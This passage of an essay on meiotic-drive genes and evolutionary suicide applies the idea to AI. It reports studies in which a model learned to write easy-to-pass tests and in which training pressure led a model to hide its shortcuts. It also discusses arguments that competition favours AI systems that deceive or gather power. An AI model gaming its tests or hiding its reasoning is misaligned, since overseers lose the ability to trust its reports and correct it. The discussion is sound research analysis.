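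Simoni and colleagues tested the construct in four cages of 600 mosquitoes. The two populations that started with it on 25% of the relevant chromosomes died out in generations 5 and 6, and the two that started at 2.5% in generations 9 and 13. Sterile females contributed to these collapses, so the experiment does not show what the skewed sex ratio would have done alone. *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression* (Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier construct that disrupted *doublesex* without skewing the sex ratio and also wiped out a caged population.

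Getting a driver to spread is harder than these results suggest. Simoni and colleagues first inserted similar constructs into other genes, but these reduced the carriers' fertility too much. One disappeared from its cages after two generations. Another lasted the eight generations of the test but raised the share of males to only about 65%.

By 2026 the main worry was resistance, meaning mutations that stop the construct from copying itself. Grilli, Vertsimakha and colleagues (2026), in *Sex distorter male drive for resistance-resilient population control*, made a version whose few female carriers are sterile and so cannot pass resistance on. The team tested it in crosses and mathematical models. Carrier males had 91% sons and passed the construct to 87% of their offspring. In a simulated population of 10^15 mosquitoes, it kept the number of fertile females below half the normal level for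 about 75 generations, compared with fewer than 25 for Simoni's construct. The population still recovered eventually because resistance evolved.

No one has yet built a self-spreading driver on the mosquito's Y chromosome, which would be the closest match to Hamilton's model. *A Y chromosome-linked genome editor for efficient population suppression* (2025) reports a partial step, a gene editor that works from the Y and spreads a mutation that makes females sterile. Field use also raises political questions. In November 2026, the SciDev.Net explainer *Malaria control* described gene-drive research as nearing Africa and discussed who would control its risks and rules. Some projects aim to stop mosquitoes from transmitting malaria rather than to make them extinct. Researchers in Tanzania want to spread genes that do this, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology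 As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026).

### Why wild species with drivers usually survive

Many wild species carry drivers on their sex chromosomes without dying out, partly because other genes suppress the drivers. Most genes pass through both sons and daughters, so Fisher's argument applies to them, and a gene that blocks the driver is favored because it produces more of the scarcer sex. In generation 12 of Hamilton's case, there are five males for every female. A father of two sons can expect about 0.8 grandchildren, while a father of one son and one daughter can expect about 2.4. A suppressor that lets a male with the driver have daughters as well as sons therefore triples his expected number of grandchildren.

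Selection for suppressors has no more foresight than selection for the driver. A suppressor spreads because its carriers have more grandchildren, and the threat of extinction doesn't make the necessary mutation more likely to arise. Hamilton pointed out that a suppressor would slow a driving Y without stopping it, so the driver could become universal while its effect stayed hidden. Crosses have revealed such hidden drivers on the X chromosome. When biologists mated fruit flies from isolated populations of *Drosophila simulans*, some hybrid males lacked the suppressors and produced offspring with skewed sex ratios.

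Whether suppressors accumulate in time depends on how fast the driver works. In Lyttle's later cage populations, they usually accumulated gradually, and the sex ratios moved back towards even. But *Experimental population-genetics of meiotic drive systems .3* (Lyttle, 1981) describes one population that was rescued by females with an extra chromosome. A fruit fly with two Xs and a Y is female, and about 4% of her eggs contain both Xs. If a driver male's Y-bearing sperm fertilises one of these eggs, the offspring is another XXY female. These females became the main source of daughters. In Lyttle's simulations, they stabilised populations at about 60% males, under conditions so severe that the populations would otherwise have died out before suppressors could accumulate.

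Wild populations contain suppressors too. Presgraves, Severance and Wilkinson (1997), in *Sex Chromosome Meiotic Drive in Stalk-Eyed Flies*, found driving X chromosomes at frequencies of 13–17% in one Malaysian species and 29% in another. Several genes weakened the driver, and one type of Y chromosome reversed its effect, so that males with both the driving X and this Y had 63% sons on average. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, surveyed 90 strains from a natural population and found widespread suppressors of Segregation Distorter, the driver Lyttle used.

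Sperm competition can stop a driver without any suppressor. *D. pseudoobscura* males with the driving X make about half as many sperm as normal males. If a female has only one mate, that is still enough to fertilise all her eggs, and a driver male passes on his X twice as often as a normal male would. If she also mates with a normal male, the driver male supplies a third of the sperm instead of half, and he passes on his X only 1.33 times as often as a normal male would. With many normal rivals, the advantage disappears. Females do not seem to avoid driver males, according to *Ancient gene drives*, a review of this system, so the protection comes from competition after mating.

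House mice provide evidence from outside the laboratory. *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* (2020) followed a population in which a driver called the t haplotype had been declining since 2002. A model predicted that 66% of newborns would carry it if each female mated with only one male, but only 11.8% of 3,126 newborns did. In the laboratory, carrier males fathered only about 11% of the offspring when they competed with normal males. At that rate, the driver should eventually disappear if more than 58% of females mate with several males, and the estimate for this population was 61%. That is only slightly above the threshold, which is itself uncertain (confidence interval 52% to 74%), but the long decline agrees with the prediction.

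Holman, Price and colleagues (2015), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of polyandry and sex-linked meiotic drive*, found that multiple mating can stop a rare driver from spreading but cannot by itself hold one at a stable frequency. Once the driver is common, its carriers mostly compete against one another, so their low sperm count matters less. A stable frequency requires some other disadvantage, such as harm to females with two copies. Such harm is often severe in fruit flies. Mackintosh and colleagues cite estimates that two copies of a driving X reduce female survival by 56% to 100%. Few females have two copies while the driver is rare, but more do as it spreads, and the harm to them eventually stops it from spreading further. A driving Y is not limited in this way because males carry only one Y.

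Other drivers are weak from the start. One on the fruit fly's X chromosome kills only half of the Y-bearing sperm cells it could, as Meng and Yamashita (2025) found in *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis*.

Geography can also help a population survive. Hamilton noted that if animals mate mainly with their neighbours, a driving Y empties its own neighbourhood and normal immigrants move in. In the simulations of mosquitoes across a landscape reported in *Anopheles homing suppression drive candidates exhibit unexpected performance differences in simulations* (2022), the construct that had emptied Simoni's cages often failed to eliminate the population and persisted alongside normal mosquitoes.

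Living species are also a biased sample. Hamilton presumed that a species would not last long if its Y chromosome readily mutated into a driver. Such extinctions could help explain why biologists have found fewer drivers on the Y than on the X.

### When a driver makes a population larger

A driver can also benefit the population it spreads through. Births usually depend on the number of females, so a moderate excess of daughters raises the birth rate. Mackintosh and colleagues modelled this with a population in which crowding reduces births. Its numbers settle at

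N = (b − 2) / (bα)

where b is the number of offspring a female has without crowding and α measures how strongly each additional adult reduces births. With b = 2.4 and α = 0.001, the population settles at 167.

Suppose a weak driver on the X becomes universal and raises the share of daughters from 50% to 62.5%. If it does no other harm, the population behaves as if b were 3, and settles at 333. It can also survive with fewer births, because each female needs only 1.6 offspring on average instead of 2.

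The benefit depends on having enough males. In simulations of small populations where males could mate up to 20 times, drivers of moderate strength made populations last longer, but very strong ones made extinction more likely. A driver that made males father only daughters, and reduced its carriers' fitness little or not at all, spread through the whole population and quickly drove it extinct. Extinction was more likely when each male could mate fewer times.

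The weak driver and the fatal one both spread because each passes to more than its share of offspring. Suppressors also spread regardless of their effect on the population. In the population of 333, males are scarce, so a gene that blocked the driver would spread by Fisher's argument. Once it had restored an even sex ratio, the population would fall back to 167.

### The mouse in Yudkowsky's post

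Yudkowsky's *Evolving to Extinction* describes a gene on the mouse's Y chromosome that makes all of a male's offspring male. This matches Hamilton's model, including the twofold advantage, but the mouse is probably the wrong example. The well-studied driver in mice is the t haplotype, which lies on chromosome 17 and impairs the swimming of sperm that carry the normal version. It does not produce all-male families. Mice also have competing genes on their X and Y chromosomes that can skew the sex ratio when one has many more copies than the other, but these are not the driver the post describes.

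Hamilton's real example of a male-producing driver came from the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*, in which a small region of a chromosome, rather than a whole Y, determines maleness. Some hybrid males had only sons. In some experiments the driver stayed common and harmed the population. In others its effect soon disappeared, perhaps because the crosses had brought the suppressors back together. In *Modeling population control via tunable sex ratio distorter gene drives*, Childs, Shabani and colleagues (2026) model engineered drivers that mimic the natural ones in such mosquitoes.

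The correction also affects Yudkowsky's suggestion that group selection may be what saves mice from extinction. The t haplotype would not cause that extinction, since it leaves the sex ratio even. Competition between the sperm of different males is enough to explain the haplotype's decline in the wild population described above, without selection among groups. A single interbreeding population would die out, as he says, if it carried a driving Y that met no suppressors and did little harm to the males carrying it.

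## What the lesson about foresight says about AI

Evolutionary suicide has two easily confused explanations. Selection has no foresight, and it favors types that do better than their rivals, regardless of the effect on the population as a whole. Applying the idea to AI requires knowing which explanation matters more, because the remedies differ. Better prediction helps with a lack of foresight, but harmful competition calls for changing what gets rewarded or for rules that bind the competitors.

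### Foresight without binding agreements

A shared fishery shows the difference between the two. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents in a simulation called GovSim, in which five fishermen share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if less than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses for good. If each fisherman takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills every time and each has 120 tons after a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets 20 tons.

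Suppose the fishermen are selfish, predict perfectly, and know that the lake will close after twelve months. In the last month, each takes all he can. In the month before, a ton left in the water would become two, but he would get only a fifth of that, or 0.4 tons, so he does better to take the ton now. Each knows the others will do the same, so he expects no fish to survive the eleventh month and has no reason to leave any in the tenth. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so they empty the lake in the first month even though they foresee the collapse. A single owner with the same foresight would leave 50 tons in the lake every month until the last, because all the new fish would be his.

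Foresight does help under some conditions. If the lake stays open indefinitely and the others hold back only as long as everyone does, a fisherman who takes the 60 tons they leave gives up 10 tons a month for good, so he is worse off from the seventh month on. But foresight gives him this reason to hold back only if one person's overfishing is enough to end the fishing. A thousand fishermen with small boats could each see the collapse coming and still have no selfish reason to stop.

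In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) applies similar reasoning to digital minds that can copy themselves. Those that hand over most of their thinking to specialized modules, or work without rest, outcompete the minds he calls eudaemonic, which stay conscious and do some things for their own sake. A million people might all want eudaemonic minds to survive, yet each would leave the expense to the others. Foresight could even speed up the loss, since a country that expected to be outcompeted might give up its eudaemonic activities before any rival forced it to.

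The reverse test changes what gets rewarded without adding foresight. Yudkowsky described a poultry-breeding case in *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* (2007). Breeding from the individual hens that laid the most eggs produced aggressive birds, which did well partly by pecking their cage-mates. When the geneticist William Muir bred from the best cages instead, the hens' survival and egg output both more than doubled within a few generations. A hen's genes now spread only if her cage-mates did well too, though the hens had no more foresight than before.

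Prediction matters more when the harm is delayed. A breeder who expected Yudkowsky's ice age could save the perfect DNA copiers by keeping some error-prone lines, and there would be no conflict of interest to overcome.

### Who applied the idea to AI

Yudkowsky has mostly used evolution as an analogy. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he points out that natural selection shaped humans only by how well they spread their genes, but produced people who use contraception. He concludes that training an AI on a score doesn't ensure that the AI will care about it. This argument doesn't involve selection driving a species extinct. *Evolving to Extinction* applies that idea to humanity, but only in a guess about the bystander effect.

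Bostrom describes a scenario in which selection drives eudaemonic minds extinct. The population as a whole may grow larger and richer, so this is replacement by a competitor rather than evolutionary suicide. He also considers a milder outcome, in which eudaemonic minds keep their numbers but control an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. He still calls this a disaster because of what they could have done with the rest.

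Bostrom's remedy is to change the incentives, for example by taxing the outsourcing of thought and subsidizing eudaemonic minds. A country that did this alone would fall behind the others. He therefore argues that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. This claim sounds too strong, given that suppressors restrain driving genes without any central authority. But the disagreement is partly about words, because Bostrom's definition includes a stable alliance or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code. It also includes a world dictatorship, which would end the competition without ensuring that anything valuable survived.

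Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made the most direct argument from selection in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection occurs wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread, and he argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions. He expects companies and armies under competitive pressure to adopt the systems that give them the most advantage, including ones that deceive people or gather power, and humans could lose control. If the AI systems went on thriving, this too would be replacement. It would be evolutionary suicide if the AI systems destroyed something they depended on, or if we treat the companies as the population and their competition destroyed the society they depend on.

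### Training follows a score that people chose

Gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, adjusts the network's internal numbers in small steps, each in the direction that most improves the network's score at that moment. Natural selection is local in the same way. In reinforcement learning, a model typically produces several answers to a question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

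*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) showed that Price's equation describes this process if one treats the possible answers as the population. Relative fitness is then the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability, and the characteristic is some trait of the answers. The equation needs a second term if the trait score of a given answer can change, as it can when researchers measure a trait inside the network.

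One test used a small language model that answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each question came with a hint presented as coming from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model later followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, it didn't. This is probably because blind guessing is right 25% of the time, so copying a hint earns more reward than guessing only if the hint is right more often than that. The final estimates from Price's equation differed from the measured changes by less than 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the wrong hint always decides the answer.

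This is a failure of foresight, because copying hints helped during training but did harm once the hints became unreliable, much as perfect copying helps until the ice age. But the match with Price's equation is weaker evidence for the analogy than it looks, because the equation holds for anything whose proportions change. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way to account for past changes, not to forecast future ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures cause a trait to become more common.

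The comparison also breaks down at the point that matters most for extinction. The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 100%, so answers have relative fitness but nothing like absolute fitness. There is no population size that could fall to zero. Nor does a common answer usually spoil conditions for the rest, since a fixed grader gives the same marks however often an answer appears. That removes the feedback through the environment that ruins Matsuda and Abrams's prey and the overcrowded populations of Parvinen and Dieckmann. (It could return if the grader were itself learning from the model's answers.)

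The gap between a measure and its purpose does carry over to AI. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

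Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. The mentions stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused them to stop in the first. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model.

Google checked a second measure, saw that the first was misleading, and changed the training. No member of an evolving species could have done this. Developers also keep saved versions of a model and can return to one from before the damage. These are large advantages over natural selection, but they depend on someone noticing the problem, and in this run the training was making shortcuts harder to notice. According to *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That would show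 developers correcting a harmful trait on purpose, provided the tests catch cheating that a model does not mention.

### A blind process can build a system that plans

Natural selection has no foresight, but it produced people, who have some. The same could be true of gradient descent, so we can infer little from its lack of foresight about whether a trained system can predict the results of its actions. An AI agent might recognize an approaching collapse even if that collapse had no influence on any step of its training.

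Yudkowsky's contraception example bears on a separate question, whether the AI would want to prevent the collapse. The AI researcher Quintin Pope disputed the comparison between evolution and AI training in two 2023 essays, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* and *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argues that evolution acts on genes, which set up a brain's way of learning and its basic rewards. The brain then learns its values during life, and evolution never adjusts them directly. Gradient descent, by contrast, acts directly on the network that produces the behaviour. He concludes that training is more like learning within one person's lifetime, and that people's failure to maximize their descendants is little evidence of what a trained AI will want.

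Yudkowsky relies on the case anyway because it is the only known instance of an optimizer producing general intelligence, and that intelligence ended up wanting something other than what it was optimized for. This shows that such a result is possible, but not that it is likely under a different method, and on that point Pope's argument is stronger. His objection doesn't apply to the five fishermen, however, because their trouble doesn't depend on how they got their goals.

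Foresight can be dangerous in a system whose goals may be wrong. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a training method on this idea, called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded the whole sequence if the program passed the tests, and the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, the reward for the first step depended only on an overseer's judgement of the tests, so writing easy tests brought no extra reward when the program later passed them.

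MONA deliberately shortens the trained system's planning horizon and leaves long-term judgment to the overseer. The system therefore can't learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't see the value of its early steps. It can also still cheat within a single step. Even so, the method counts against treating short-sightedness as the root of the problem. Neither natural selection nor MONA uses a step's distant results, but selection depends on reproduction relative to rivals, while MONA depends on the overseer's forecast of whether the step will turn out well.

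### Competition between AI agents and firms

Rival agents or firms resemble the biology more closely than a single training run does, since there really are several parties, and one can gain at another's expense. Yudkowsky himself supplied an objection to carrying the comparison too far. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* disputes the claim that limited resources and competition are enough to produce evolution. To build complex adaptations, he argues, there must be

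- things that replicate,
- substantial variation in their characteristics,
- substantial variation in how much they reproduce,
- a persistent correlation between the two,
- accurate inheritance over many generations,
- frequent births that replace much of the population,
- and many repetitions of all this.

Corporations lack the reliable inheritance that natural selection needs, because a spin-off company need not resemble its parent and chief executives can't be copied. They have also had too few generations, perhaps ten. A gene that raises fitness by 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and takes 768 generations to do so.

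AI systems do better on inheritance, since software copies exactly. But selection requires variation, and exact copies don't vary. Yudkowsky endorses a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, that would use this to stop nanodevices from evolving. The devices' makers would encrypt the instructions for copying them, so that any error ruins the result. Bostrom thinks advanced minds could prevent copying errors in the same way, but points out that new variants would still arise through learning and new combinations of parts.

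In AI today, most new variants come from engineers, who can think ahead. One could instead treat the engineers' methods as the population. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) models selection among training recipes, where recipes that score well on an evaluation become the parents of the next round. It notes that real performance can get worse if the evaluation rewards a proxy. A population of recipes meets more of the seven conditions than corporations do, though it has been through very few generations.

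The best reply, from a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, is that the conditions are for building complex structures, while a single round of selection can have dramatic results without building anything. For example, if self-copying machines contain a circuit that stops them from multiplying and one machine loses that circuit, its descendants will take over. Most of the examples of evolutionary suicide also required no new complex structure. The *Pseudomonas* cheaters that destroyed their cultures had lost the ability to make an enzyme, which is much easier than evolving a new one. Hendrycks's warning is likewise strongest where the competitive advantage comes from dropping something, such as a safety check or a limit on what an agent may do, and weakest where it requires AI systems to evolve elaborate new abilities unaided.

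Piatti and colleagues used GovSim to study how language-model agents behave when they share a resource. They ran the lake and two similar scenarios, a pasture and a river that factories pollute. Each run had five agents, all using the same model. After each month's harvest, the agents learned what the others had taken and could talk to each other. A run succeeded if the resource lasted twelve months. The table covers some of the fifteen models, with fifteen runs for each.

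| Model | Runs that lasted twelve months | Average months survived | Average total harvest per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 |

The agents in the last row emptied the resource in the first month every time and got a sixth of the 120 units they could have had.

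Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their actions. They found that the resource lasted longer when they added a hint about what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording of the hint, in which each agent is told that if everyone takes more than a stated amount, the resource will shrink next month. Foresight did help here, but the hint also coordinated the five agents by giving them the same number to aim at. And because the agents were copies of one model with identical instructions, asking "what if everyone did this?" came close to predicting what the others would actually do. That question would be a worse guide among agents with different goals.

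Another experiment came closer to that situation. After four GPT-4o agents had spent three months together, a newcomer joined them with instructions to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average harvest dropped from 66.0 to 34.8. In some runs, the group talked the newcomer into restraint. In general, communication cut overuse by 21%.

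These models date from 2024 and earlier. Current ones are far better at the arithmetic, but more reasoning may not be enough. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that some models trained to reason at length before answering contributed less to a common pool than ordinary models did. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) had four agents manage households that shared a renewable reserve of electricity. Each agent's goal was to maintain its own household's supply, and none was instructed to protect the reserve. In one condition, peak renewable supply exceeded what the households needed from the reserve, so meeting their immediate needs need not have conflicted with conserving it. The researchers separately calculated whether a central planner could have sustained the reserve. They describe the outcome as self-defeating overuse and a failure of coordination.

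Other recent versions of GovSim vary what the agents can do. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes the conversation and the hint, so agents must coordinate using only the resource level and the record of past harvests. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies agents that govern the commons through rules they can change.

GovSim, however, tests only half of the comparison with evolutionary suicide, because a greedy agent harvests more but doesn't leave more copies of itself. Greed therefore can't spread by selection as it did among the bacteria. A closer test would start with a mixture of restrained and greedy agents, replace the least successful with copies of the most successful after each season, and let the resource carry over between seasons.
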